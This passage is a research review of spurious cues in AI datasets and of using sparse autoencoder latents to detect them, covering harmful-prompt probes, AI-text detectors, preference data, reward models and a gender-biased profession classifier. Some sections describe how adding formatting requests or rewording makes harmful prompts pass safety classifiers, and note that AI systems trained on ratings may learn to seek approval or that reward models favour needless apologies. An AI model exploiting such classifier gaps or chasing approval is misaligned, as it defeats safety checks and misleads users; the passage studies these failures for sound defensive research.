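*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) examined harmful-request probes without an SAE. It compared them with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts how often each word occurs in each class and combines the odds for all the words in a new text. The classifier used single words and sequences of two or three words, and was tested on pairs of datasets that included HarmBench and Alpaca. Its accuracy was 84 to 100%, mostly above 95%, close to the probes' 98% or more.

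This result shows that the datasets are easy to separate, but it doesn't identify a spurious cue. Naive Bayes uses every word it counts, including words like "bomb" that are legitimate evidence of harm. Wang and colleagues used a standard word counter that ignores punctuation by default, so unless they changed that setting, their classifier couldn't have detected a question mark or a closing bracket.

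Wang and colleagues' next experiment was better suited to finding the cue. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For a small Gemma 3 model, a probe trained on HarmBench and Alpaca classified 98.6% of the original test prompts correctly but only 24.5% of the harmless versions, flagging the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, accuracy rose to 90.5%, which showed that the probe was relying heavily on phrasing. The experiment needed no SAE, but the researchers had to suspect phrasing before they could design it.

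Their probes also generalised far worse than DeepMind's. After training on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions, the probes flagged between 0 and 7.5% of HarmBench's harmful prompts, depending on the model. The cue that Smith and colleagues found would explain this. If the harmful training examples are questions, a probe can learn to classify questions as harmful, and it will then classify HarmBench's instructions as harmless.

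Cleaner data may explain DeepMind's better result, but the studies also used different metrics. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, while Smith and colleagues measured AUC. On new data, the scores of all prompts can shift together, which can sharply reduce accuracy but leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

### Formatting requests in synthetic prompts

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. Some of the classifiers used SAE latents as input, and much of their training data was synthetic. They present the work as preliminary.

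One latent often had a large negative weight, so the classifier treated it as evidence that a prompt was harmless. It was active on requests for academic formatting, such as a length of 2,000 words or headers in italics. In three of the synthetic datasets, it was active on 10 to 15% of the prompts, and a large majority of these were harmless. The researchers note that the association holds in the training data and is understandable, since someone who asks for italic headers is probably writing a paper. It is still a poor indicator of whether a prompt is harmful, because anyone can ask for italic headers.

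They then set the latent to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on most of the synthetic test sets and stayed about the same on a set called "human". The synthetic test sets probably contained the same cue as the training data, so the drop doesn't mean that the latent was good evidence. A developer with only those test sets would have concluded that the latent should stay.

The ordinary classifier had also learned the cue. When Bricken and colleagues added formatting requests to harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier rated nearly all of them harmless. For comparison, they looked for cues without the SAE by examining the individual numbers in the activation vector that had the largest weights. The prompts in which these numbers were highest often included thanks for help, but adding thanks to harmful prompts had far less effect. Single numbers in the vector are a weak baseline,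 and running the complete probe over general text, as Kantamneni and colleagues did later, would have been a fairer comparison.

Bricken and colleagues also mention word counting, but they set it aside without reporting a test because, they say, it fails to capture high-level abstractions. That objection isn't very convincing for this cue, since requests about word limits, italics and headers use a small vocabulary. A list of the words most typical of harmless prompts might well have included "italics".

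### Counting before looking inside a model

Simple counts can find most of the cues described so far. Counting last tokens finds the full stops, trailing spaces and closing brackets, counting question marks finds the missing harmful questions, and comparing average text length by class would reveal the news topics. Someone who ran these counts on every new dataset would not need a language model or an SAE to find these cues, but each count covers only what its author thought to check.

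None of these researchers started by counting words or tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tallied last tokens only to confirm a pattern they had found through the latent. Smith and colleagues looked at the latent first and then the prompts, and don't report a classifier based on word counts. Wang and colleagues trained one to judge how easy the task was, but didn't publish a list of its most predictive words.

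Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to a direct comparison. They trained detectors on 106,413 human peer reviews from two machine learning conferences and matching AI-generated reviews. Every detector was almost perfect. One was a logistic regression on the output of gram2vec, which measures more than 930 properties of a text, including punctuation marks, parts of speech and function words. Its AUC rounded to 1.00. The researchers took the scores as a sign that the dataset contained giveaways, and used SAE latents to identify them.

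| Cue, after the latent's description | Human reviews with the cue | AI reviews with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Double colon after a bold section heading | 11 | 54,293 (GPT-4o) |
| Opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 (Llama 3.1) |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 (Llama 3.1) |
| "See" as a pointer to another place | 42,744 | 755 |
| Closing bracket followed by a full stop or similar | 45,779 | 30 |

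The gram2vec classifier was enough to signal a problem. Its weights correspond to named properties, so a person could have read them, but Dugan and colleagues used the classifier only as an accuracy benchmark. The weights would probably have pointed to punctuation in general. The latents identified a more specific cue, a colon after a bold heading. Colons are ordinary in any review, so only that position is informative.

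Counts are much less useful on varied data. Dugan and colleagues also used COLING, a collection of human texts and texts from 41 language models across many domains. On held-out texts from the same mix, the gram2vec classifier had an AUC of 0.82, classifiers on SAE latents had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.995, and a fine-tuned language model had an AUC of 0.998. A near-perfect score from simple counts is a good warning that a dataset is too easy, but a mediocre score doesn't show that it is free of cues.

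Dugan and colleagues also scored every description to catch misleading ones, and for the table above they kept only latents whose predicted and actual activations had a rank correlation above 0.85. That filter could well have rejected a description like the one for latent 105150. However, in an informal check, about half of the descriptions were still too broad to some degree.

A Gemini model rewrote reviews to remove one cue at a time, which tested whether the detectors depended on these cues. On the peer reviews, the detector's score moved in the expected direction for 89 to 99% of the latents.

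### When formatting counts as evidence

Kantamneni and colleagues treated the full stop as spurious because it has nothing to do with the content of the texts. Dugan and colleagues doubt that this is reason enough to exclude formatting cues from AI detection. They argue that if AI systems consistently format their writing in an unusual way, there is a good case for letting a detector use that formatting. They would have the developer judge each cue separately, using the list of latents as a guide.

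On this view, a trailing space is a bad cue because it comes from how the human texts were stored, and another collection may not have it. The double colon is harder to judge. It could be a consistent feature of GPT-4o's writing or a product of the particular prompt that generated the reviews. Finding out requires looking for the cue in texts from other sources, because a latent's description and the original dataset are not enough.

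In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on COLING and compared individual latents across domains and text generators. They also used a separate dataset to test which latents responded to superficial properties and to deliberate attempts to disguise the text. Two latents that detected particular model families were very sensitive to sentence length. Otherwise, the latents that responded to superficial properties overlapped little with the ones that mattered most to the detector. The strongest latents seemed to track habits of style, such as wordy introductions and needless repetition. Formatting giveaways are common in human-versus-AI datasets but don't explain all of a detector's success.

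That conclusion depends on how Kuznetsov and colleagues interpreted the latents, and their interpretations sometimes differed sharply from the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. They associated one latent with excessive complexity, while Neuronpedia's description mentioned mathematical expressions. They associated another with assertive claims, while Neuronpedia described it as keywords about diabetes.

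Wrong descriptions matter even more when software uses them to choose which latents a person sees. Before searching for correlations, the tool in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses a language model to discard latents whose descriptions concern generic formatting or grammar. This avoids trivial results, but the filter would probably discard a latent accurately described as "full stops" and keep latent 105150, because "statistical or numerical data" sounds like a topic.

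## Searching whole text collections for unexpected patterns

Researchers found the formatting cues by comparing two classes of text, but SAE latents can also describe a collection that has no classes. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* records which of tens of thousands of concepts occur in each document, then searches those records for differences between collections and for concepts that often occur together.

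### One vector per document

Jiang and colleagues run each document through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with an SAE from Goodfire that has 65,536 latents. Llama only processes the documents, which can come from any person or model. For each latent, the researchers keep the highest activation anywhere in the document. If the snow latent has activations of 0, 2.1, 7.9 and 0 on a four-token text, its entry for that text is 7.9. Each document becomes a list of 65,536 numbers, nearly all of which have a description attached. To compare collections, the researchers record only whether each latent was active in each document.

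Taking the maximum discards position, so this method would miss the full stop that distinguished ChatGPT's texts, because nearly every text contains a full stop somewhere. Long documents also activate more latents by accident. If a latent has a stray activation on one token in a thousand, it will be active in about 10% of 100-token documents and 63% of 1,000-token documents. A difference in length between two collections can therefore look like a difference in content.

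The dictionary also limits what a search can find. Goodfire trained this SAE on chatbot conversations, and about 4,000 latents have no description, possibly because the company removed many that concerned harmful content. A search for toxic material may therefore miss some of it.

### Comparing two collections

To compare collections A and B, the researchers compute for each latent i

dᵢ = share of documents in A with latent i active − share of documents in B with latent i active

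With more than two collections, they subtract a latent's highest share in any other collection from its share in the target, so it scores well only if it is much more common in the target than in any other. They take up to 200 latents with the largest differences and have a language model write new descriptions of them, then condense the descriptions into at most ten hypotheses.

They tested the subtraction on two sets of texts with known differences, film descriptions sorted by genre and 500 chatbot responses that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 different tones. GPT-5 then judged how well the top five latents matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The latents averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. When GPT-5 itself received both collections and had to name the main difference in a sentence, it averaged 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on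 tones, so asking a strong model directly worked better for genres and about as well for tones.

In a harder test, with no known answers, Jiang and colleagues looked for what distinguished one recent chatbot from nine others across 1,000 prompts, with Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro each as the target in turn. For each prompt, the rival method gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost model, the target's response beside the others and had it list properties that only the target had, with a category and short description of each. It then reduced these lists to at most ten hypotheses, either by summarising them in batches or by grouping similar descriptions into ten clusters and naming each cluster. A language model then checked every hypothesis, from the SAE or the rival method, against every response.

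The table gives the largest confirmed difference that each method found, in percentage points over the closest other chatbot.

| Target | SAE | Language model, clustering | Language model, summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 46.3 (offers further help) | 46.1 (the same) | 17.7 (anticipates needs, offers to refine) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1 (tables) | 34.6 (tables) | 16.6 (summary sections such as "TL;DR") |
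| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.9 (opens with "Of course!" or similar) | 13.1 (engaging opening remarks) | 7.6 (extended analogies) |

The clustering method found the same leading habit as the SAE for two of the three chatbots, at nearly the same size. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it also found the openings but described them more vaguely, which makes the description harder to confirm. Part of the SAE's advantage is therefore that its descriptions are specific enough for a judge to check.

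The SAE also found garbled characters in GPT-OSS-120B's responses (35.4 points), which neither rival listed. The cause could be an error in storing the text rather than the model itself, and a count of unusual characters would also have found them.

On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences than those from the other methods. But when only two collections were compared, such as responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a notice that it was being evaluated, the SAE's hypotheses together covered the target's distinctive responses about as well as the other methods' hypotheses, or slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models remain useful for simple comparisons.

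They applied the same idea to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, looking for latents that became more common with each generation. For example, offers of a personalised follow-up began with GPT-4.1. They also searched for linked concepts in prompts and responses and found signs that newer models increasingly personify objects when asked to play a role, which they confirmed on 185 new role-play prompts.

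### The claim of 2 to 8 times lower cost

The claimed saving is a ratio of token counts, not costs. The SAE method sends some tokens through Llama, which processes them without generating text, and the rest through Gemini, which generates descriptions and hypotheses. The rival methods rely almost entirely on Gemini. The table compares the SAE method with whichever rival used fewer tokens. The last column, calculated from those counts, gives the ratio of Llama to Gemini token prices at which the SAE method would stop saving money.

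| Comparison | SAE: Llama tokens | SAE: Gemini tokens | Rival: all tokens | Ratio of totals | Break-even price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot against nine | 2.4 million | 1.1 million | 25.3 million | 7.2 | about 10 |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.34 million | 0.36 million | 1.3 million | 1.9 | about 1.9 |
| Evaluation or deployment notice against none | 6.3 million | 1.1 million | 13.3 million | 1.8 | about 1.7 |

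(The break-even figures ignore the small cost of the rival's clustering and the higher price of generated text. Counting the latter would favour the SAE, because the rival writes more.)

The SAE's cost saving is robust in the comparison with nine chatbots, because the SAE method processes each response once and reuses the result, while the competing method reprocesses responses for every comparison. The saving could easily disappear in the two-way comparisons, because running a 70-billion-parameter model to process the text may well cost twice as much per token as running a small commercial model, and cheaper language models would reduce the saving further.

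A stronger model in the rival method would cost more but might close the gap in quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and much better models have appeared since. GPT-5's score on film genres suggests that the choice of model matters, though that test was easy. The effect on the comparison with nine chatbots is harder to predict, because some of the rival method's weakness there comes from condensing thousands of separate observations into ten statements, which a better model would also have to do.

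### Concepts that occur together

The search for correlations looks within one collection for pairs of latents that appear in the same documents more often than chance would explain. With 65,536 latents there are about 2.1 billion pairs, so the ranking matters a great deal. Jiang and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j))] / −ln P(i, j)

P(i) is the share of documents in which latent i is active, and P(i, j) is the share in which latents i and j are both active. The score is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they only occur together.

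Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) favours rare latents that often occur together. Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents, and a latent for Croatian is active in 12 of them, a latent for emojis in 20, and both in 10. Their NPMI is ln(0.01 / 0.00024) / 4.61, or 0.81. If latents for programming and for questions are each active in 300 documents and together in 200, their NPMI is 0.50, although that pattern covers twenty times as many documents.

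Most high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" with "pet". The researchers therefore use a separate model that turns text into vectors to keep only pairs whose descriptions have dissimilar meanings. On real data, they also drop pairs whose members respond to the same or neighbouring words.

To test the search, they hid patterns in ordinary text from The Pile by adding Croatian passages full of emojis, baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The economic texts contain two patterns, because their subject is paired with both an academic tone and a conservative slant. They again compared the search with a language model, which received 1,000 texts at a time and was asked for up to ten correlations between meaningfully different features, "even if small".

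The SAE search recovered the patterns from a collection of 1,000 texts, ten of them planted. When the same texts were reshuffled, the language model found the patterns in some runs and missed them in others. The researchers repeated the test on 10,000 texts, which the language model read in ten batches. The table shows in how many batches the model found a related correlation.

| Planted pattern | 0.2% of texts planted | 0.5% | 1% |
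|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian with emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball with slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics with academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics with conservative slant | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The SAE search found pairs related to the planted patterns throughout this range, but the comparison favored it. At 0.2%, each batch of 1,000 texts given to the language model contained about two planted ones, while the SAE search counted over all 10,000 texts. The language model could also name only ten correlations per batch, so listing a rare pattern could mean leaving out a common one. The SAE's list had no such limit. The SAE was also scored generously. A latent for Russian counted as a match for Croatian, and one for "valley girl" speech counted as a match for slang. At 1%, the language model named every planted pattern in at least one batch, so a person who read all its suggestions would have come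 across each of them.

A fairer baseline would have a language model tag each document, then count which tags co-occur. This would remove the batch limit and the ten-item limit, but someone would have to choose the tags or let the model invent them, and the model would have to write tags for every document. The SAE supplies the tags in a single pass over the text.

To test how many of the proposed pairs hold up on real data, Jiang and colleagues took 5,000 online comments from the CivilComments dataset and 5,000 texts from The Pile, had a language model check each concept separately, and recalculated the NPMI. The SAE's pairs generally scored higher than those from the language model or from a correlated topic model, a statistical method that groups words into topics. This is partly expected, because the SAE search selects for high NPMI and the language model did not.

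In the comments, latents for offensive language occurred together with latents for race, gender and religion, which matters to anyone training a toxicity filter on them. The language model proposed no pairs linking offensive language to any of these. Most of its pairs for the comments concerned politics, such as sarcasm paired with Donald Trump. In The Pile, both the SAE and the language model linked questions and answers with software. This link came from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer websites.

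The most useful discovery came from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open chatbot. In a sample of 10,000 training conversations, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt co-occurred with a latent for "hope" in the response. Many answers to maths problems ended with "I hope it is correct", because the dataset's creators had asked the model that wrote the answers to use that phrase. The language model's 100 suggestions for this dataset did not include the pattern.

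The researchers then gave Tulu 3 new prompts to see which ones produced the phrase. It appeared mainly when a problem had several parts and involved a character, but it also appeared in answers to some coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from the same family of base models, never used it. This test shows that Tulu 3 learned the pattern from its training data, although nobody retrained it on cleaned data to check that the habit disappeared. A simpler search might also have worked, because the phrase is fixed. A list of the most common word sequences in the responses would probably have contained it, and reading a few of the matching prompts would have revealed the link to math.

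### Proposing patterns that predict a label

When a collection has labels, the search can look for patterns that predict them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, which trains an SAE on text embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts. The method then selects latents that predict a target, such as how many clicks a headline received. The automatic description of each selected latent serves as a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

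The selection can use LASSO, a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. Ranking latents one by one, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, can return several versions of the same concept, while LASSO tends to drop a latent that adds nothing to those already chosen. Any other statistical model can replace LASSO, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) uses one that holds other variables fixed during selection.

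On synthetic datasets with known answers, HypotheSAEs scored at least 0.06 higher than competing methods in F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposals that are correct with the share of true patterns found. On real datasets, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings, using 10 to 100 times less computation than recent methods based on language models. These results support Peng and colleagues' argument for using SAEs to find unknown concepts.

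### What human feedback rewards

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. A person sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. The chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people's choices contain an unwanted pattern, the chatbot may learn it.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, adapted the approach of HypotheSAEs to seven preference datasets. They subtract the embedding of response B from that of response A and train a small SAE on the differences, with 32 latents of which about four are active per pair. An activation can be negative, so a latent for emojis is positive if A has more of them and negative if B does. For each latent they then fit

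P(A preferred) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

where z is the latent's activation, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The length term is there because annotators often favour longer answers, and without it latents that mostly track length would come out on top.

The strongest preference on LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, was against refusals, which lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the response pairs that most strongly activated the refusal feature, they found that the refusals were usually appropriate and that the preferred response often contained unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, annotators instead marked down responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests.

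The Community Alignment dataset contains a clearer spurious correlation. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators identified as politically centrist or left-leaning, seemingly because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on this data could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even where it is relevant.

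Movva and colleagues tested a correction on the LMArena data by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the pairs where the refusal latent was strongest, then training a reward model on the result. With 1,000 pairs swapped, accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on other skills stayed within the margin of error.

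Retraining with the swapped votes had a large effect, but those votes were not mistakes like CoLA's lost asterisks. The visitors did prefer those answers, and the researchers overruled them for safety reasons. The test also did not compare this way of choosing pairs with any other. Refusals use stock phrases, and in a side check a language model picked out explicit refusals directly, so swapping the pairs it flagged might have worked as well. Finding the unsafe votes did not require an SAE either, since Movva and colleagues note that another team had found many of the site's votes at odds with safety by prompting language models and clustering their output.

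Inverse Constitutional AI, a rival to the SAE method, shows preference pairs to a language model, asks it for principles that would explain the choices, and then groups and ranks them. A comparison took each method's top ten patterns on each of five datasets. Of the SAE's 50 patterns, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the rival's 50. The rival missed the preferences for unsafe answers and for heavy formatting. When one regression included both sets, 34 of the SAE's patterns and 21 of the rival's remained significant, so each method had found patterns that the other missed. The rival did better on one safety dataset, with eight significant patterns to the SAE's four.

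They also replaced the SAE with simpler ways of splitting up the embeddings, which produced fewer components that a person could name. On average, 19.6 of the SAE's 32 latents had a description that significantly predicted their activation, compared with 12.7 for the 32 embedding dimensions with the highest variance and 4.9 for PCA.

However, the latents leave out a good deal of what predicts people's choices. A classifier that used all 32 had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. The gap was much wider on HH-RLHF, at 0.587 against 0.789, so the named patterns miss most of what a model can learn from that dataset.

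### Latents inside a preference model

Earlier work looked for unwanted preferences in the trained model instead of the data. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, itself trained on HH-RLHF. They took the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gap, quickly approximated each latent's effect on the reward, then ablated the 300 latents with the largest estimated effects one at a time.

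Web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the reward. Ablating one latent for "I don't know" raised a response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Thanks and apologies raised the reward. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its reward, as did admitting to a nonexistent error.

Tests with such prompts confirmed that the cues mattered, but ablating latents usually removed only part of the cues' effect. For web addresses, ablating the five most influential latents still left a gap between responses with and without a link. The researchers did not retrain the model on corrected data.

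In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether someone could have found the same cues by reading high-scoring responses and editing them, which he said developers already do. Riggs and Brinkmann had not tested this. Riggs replied that the latents would help people make clean edits, because a person who shortens a response may also remove its final punctuation without noticing that the model rewards it.

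Another reader counted strings in the training data. In pairs where only one response contained "https://", that response was rejected 940 times and preferred 199 times, a rejection rate of 83%. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165, a rate of 58%. The model's bias against links therefore reflects a strong pattern in the data, which a one-line count can confirm once someone thinks to check for links.

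Counting phrases in the training data would not have explained the reward for "Thank you. No problem!". As far as Riggs knew, the assistant never used that phrase in the data, though it did reply "My pleasure" to thanks. The model had apparently extended a reasonable pattern to text unlike its training data. Searching the dataset alone, with or without an SAE, could at most have found the original pattern.

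## Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used a method called SHIFT to correct a classifier that was meant to distinguish professors from nurses but mostly distinguished men from women. They ablated 55 latents and retrained the last step of the classifier, which made it about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. SHIFT needs no training examples in which gender and profession disagree. The result was much better than in the reward model, a larger problem, where ablating latents removed only part of the bias against web addresses.

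### Two rules that fit the same labels

The training data consist of biographies of male professors, labelled 0, and female nurses, labelled 1. Marks and colleagues call this the ambiguous set, because either profession or gender predicts its labels perfectly.

| Biography | Label if the rule is profession | Label if the rule is gender | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 0 | 0 | yes |
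| Female nurse | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Female professor | 0 | 1 | no |
| Male nurse | 1 | 0 | no |

Both rules reach the same loss on these labels, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor either one. Another million biographies of the same two kinds wouldn't change that. The classifier will therefore follow whichever rule it picks up more easily, unless somebody supplies a judgement from outside the data.

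In this case the classifier learned to detect gender. Marks and colleagues tested it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. With activations from Pythia-70M, its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50% for each. One plausible reason is that English biographies repeat "he" or "she" in almost every sentence, while a word like "dissertation" might occur once. The classifier uses the average of the activations over all tokens, so a cue that recurs throughout a text affects it strongly.

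Correction methods such as group DRO need examples that separate the two signals, and Marks and colleagues describe two situations where no such examples are available. In one, the classes may come from different sources, so every example has features of its source. The other is when people train an AI system by rating its answers. On questions the raters can easily check, the good answers are also the ones they approve of, so nobody can tell from the ratings whether the system has learned to aim for good answers or for approval.

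Marks and colleagues also argue, more basically, that gender is a problem here because nobody intended the classifier to use it. Methods that look for cues with weak or unstable predictive power miss this problem, because an unintended cue can predict the labels perfectly.

### The biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They searched a web crawl for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They removed this opening sentence so that a classifier has to predict the job from the rest of the text. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, and acknowledge that this allows for only two genders and leaves out people who fit neither.

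Whether to call gender "spurious" depends on what the classifier is for. Outside an artificial dataset, gender carries some information about occupation. Most nurses are women, and a classifier that uses this fact may well make fewer mistakes overall. De-Arteaga and colleagues give a reason to exclude gender anyway when recruiters use such classifiers to find candidates. If women are a minority in an occupation and the classifier recognises a smaller share of the women than of the men, women are an even smaller minority among the people it finds. For example, if women make up 20% of an occupation and the classifier recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men, then women are 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.64), or about 16%, of the people it recognises.

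### Measuring how much the classifier relies on each latent

SHIFT begins by finding the latents that matter to the classifier. Marks and colleagues placed SAEs at many points in the network. For Pythia-70M there were 19 of them: one for the embeddings (the vectors that stand for the input tokens before any processing), and three for each of the six layers. They measured the importance of a latent by its indirect effect:

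IE(m; a; x) = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

Here x is a biography, a is the latent's activation and m is a number that depends on the classifier's output. do(a = 0) means running the model on x with a forced to zero and everything after it recomputed. For m, the researchers suggest the loss, −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A positive effect then means that the loss rises when the latent is set to zero, so the classifier was relying on it.

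Computing this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every latent on every biography. A cheaper estimate uses the slope of m at the latent's current activation:

IE ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (0 − a)

A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives the slopes for all latents at once, but the resulting estimates can be poor when the classifier is confident. In an invented example, the classifier's score for "nurse" on a nurse's biography is 1 + 0.5·a, where a is the activation of a latent for the word "she". When a is 4, the score is 3, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. When a is zero, the score is 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. The true indirect effect is therefore 0.26, but the slope at a = 4 gives an estimate of only 0.09, because small changes in the score barely affect the loss when the classifier is nearly certain.

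Marks and colleagues found that slope estimates were accurate in most of the network but too low in its early layers. They therefore used integrated gradients, which averages the slope over ten points between zero and the actual activation. In the invented example, this gives 0.29, much closer to the true value.

They summed each latent's effects over the tokens of each biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the latents whose average exceeded a threshold. This left 67 latents for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B, a larger model.

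### Judging the latents by hand

The researchers then judged whether each latent was relevant to telling professors from nurses. They used Neuronpedia, which shows the texts where a latent is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to produce.

One Pythia latent was active on words about women in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers marked it for removal. They kept another that was active on nursing words such as "RN" and "nurse". In total, they judged 55 of the 67 Pythia latents and 43 of the 46 Gemma latents to be irrelevant.

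Judging the latents was probably easier here than on most tasks. Machine learning researchers rated latents and neurons for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100. The most influential latents for this task averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen latents and 36.0 for the most influential neurons for this task.

Gemma also had latents that were active mainly on the marker that opens every text. Some of these had large effects, but the researchers couldn't interpret them, so they excluded them from the analysis and left them in the model. SHIFT can only remove latents that a person can interpret, so it misses any cue in an uninterpretable latent or in the SAE's error term.

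The judging step arguably brings in the missing examples by another route, because Neuronpedia shows latents on general text, which includes male nurses and female professors. A person reading that text can see that a latent for "she" is active whatever the woman's job is. The text has no labels, though, so the claim that the method works without disambiguating labels still holds. The ambiguous biographies alone would probably have been enough too. Someone who saw only those couldn't rule out that the latent detects "she" only when it refers to a nurse, but few people would take that possibility seriously.

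With subtler concepts, the rival interpretation may be quite reasonable. Suppose a classifier should detect true statements, and the rival signal is whether experts believe them. A latent for truth and a latent for expert opinion would be active on nearly the same texts, so inspecting them would not resolve the ambiguity in the labels.

### Ablation and retraining

The last two steps are to set the irrelevant latents to zero and, optionally, to train a new classifier on the ablated model's activations for the same ambiguous set. This training changes only the logistic regression, whereas researchers later ablated latents while fine-tuning the language model itself.

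Retraining on the ambiguous set can work, even though its labels still match gender as closely as before, because ablation has changed the activations. Profession becomes the easier pattern to learn if ablation has removed most of the information about gender. If enough of that information remains, the new classifier will learn to use it and the bias will return, so retraining also tests how thoroughly the ablation worked.

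Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with several alternatives. Some are "skylines", which use information SHIFT doesn't have and show what a better-informed method could achieve.

| Method | What the researchers did | Information beyond the ambiguous set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Trained a classifier on the ambiguous set | none |
| Random | Ablated as many latents as SHIFT, chosen at random | none |
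| Concept bottleneck probing (CBP) | Trained a classifier that sees only similarities to 20 chosen words | a list of words about the two professions |
| SHIFT | Ablated the latents they judged irrelevant | a judgement of each latent |
| SHIFT + retrain | Did the same, then trained a new classifier on the ambiguous set | a judgement of each latent |
| Neuron skyline | Set the 55 or 43 neurons that most affected gender accuracy to their averages | gender labels on the balanced set |
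| Feature skyline | Ablated the 55 or 43 latents that most affected gender accuracy | gender labels on the balanced set |
| Oracle | Trained a classifier on the balanced set | profession labels for all four groups |

They also tried SHIFT with neurons in place of latents but gave up because almost none of the neurons were interpretable.

The next table gives the results on the balanced set, in percent. The ideal gender accuracy is 50%, because the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender only by chance. The worst-group figures are for profession accuracy.

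| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| CBP | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT + retrain | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
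| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

After retraining, SHIFT was within 3 points of the oracle on every measure for both models. Gender accuracy stayed near 50%, so the new classifier did not go back to relying on gender. The ablated activations may still contain some trace of gender, which a classifier trained directly on gender labels might find. Ablating random latents had no effect, so the choice of latents matters.

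The neuron skyline did badly even though it used gender labels. For Gemma, its worst-group accuracy was lower than the untouched classifier's. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons that matter most for gender also help to identify the profession, so removing them makes the profession harder to identify too.

### What the averages hide

The accuracy figures allow a further calculation. Let c be the profession accuracy on the two groups that were in the training data (male professors and female nurses), and d the accuracy on the two that weren't (female professors and male nurses). On the training groups, an output that matches the profession also matches the gender. On the other groups, an output that matches the profession gets the gender wrong. So

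profession accuracy = (c + d) / 2 and gender accuracy = (c + 1 − d) / 2

which gives

c = profession + gender − ½ and d = profession − gender + ½

| Model and method | Accuracy on the training groups (c) | Accuracy on the other groups (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| Pythia, SHIFT | 92.5% | 84.5% |
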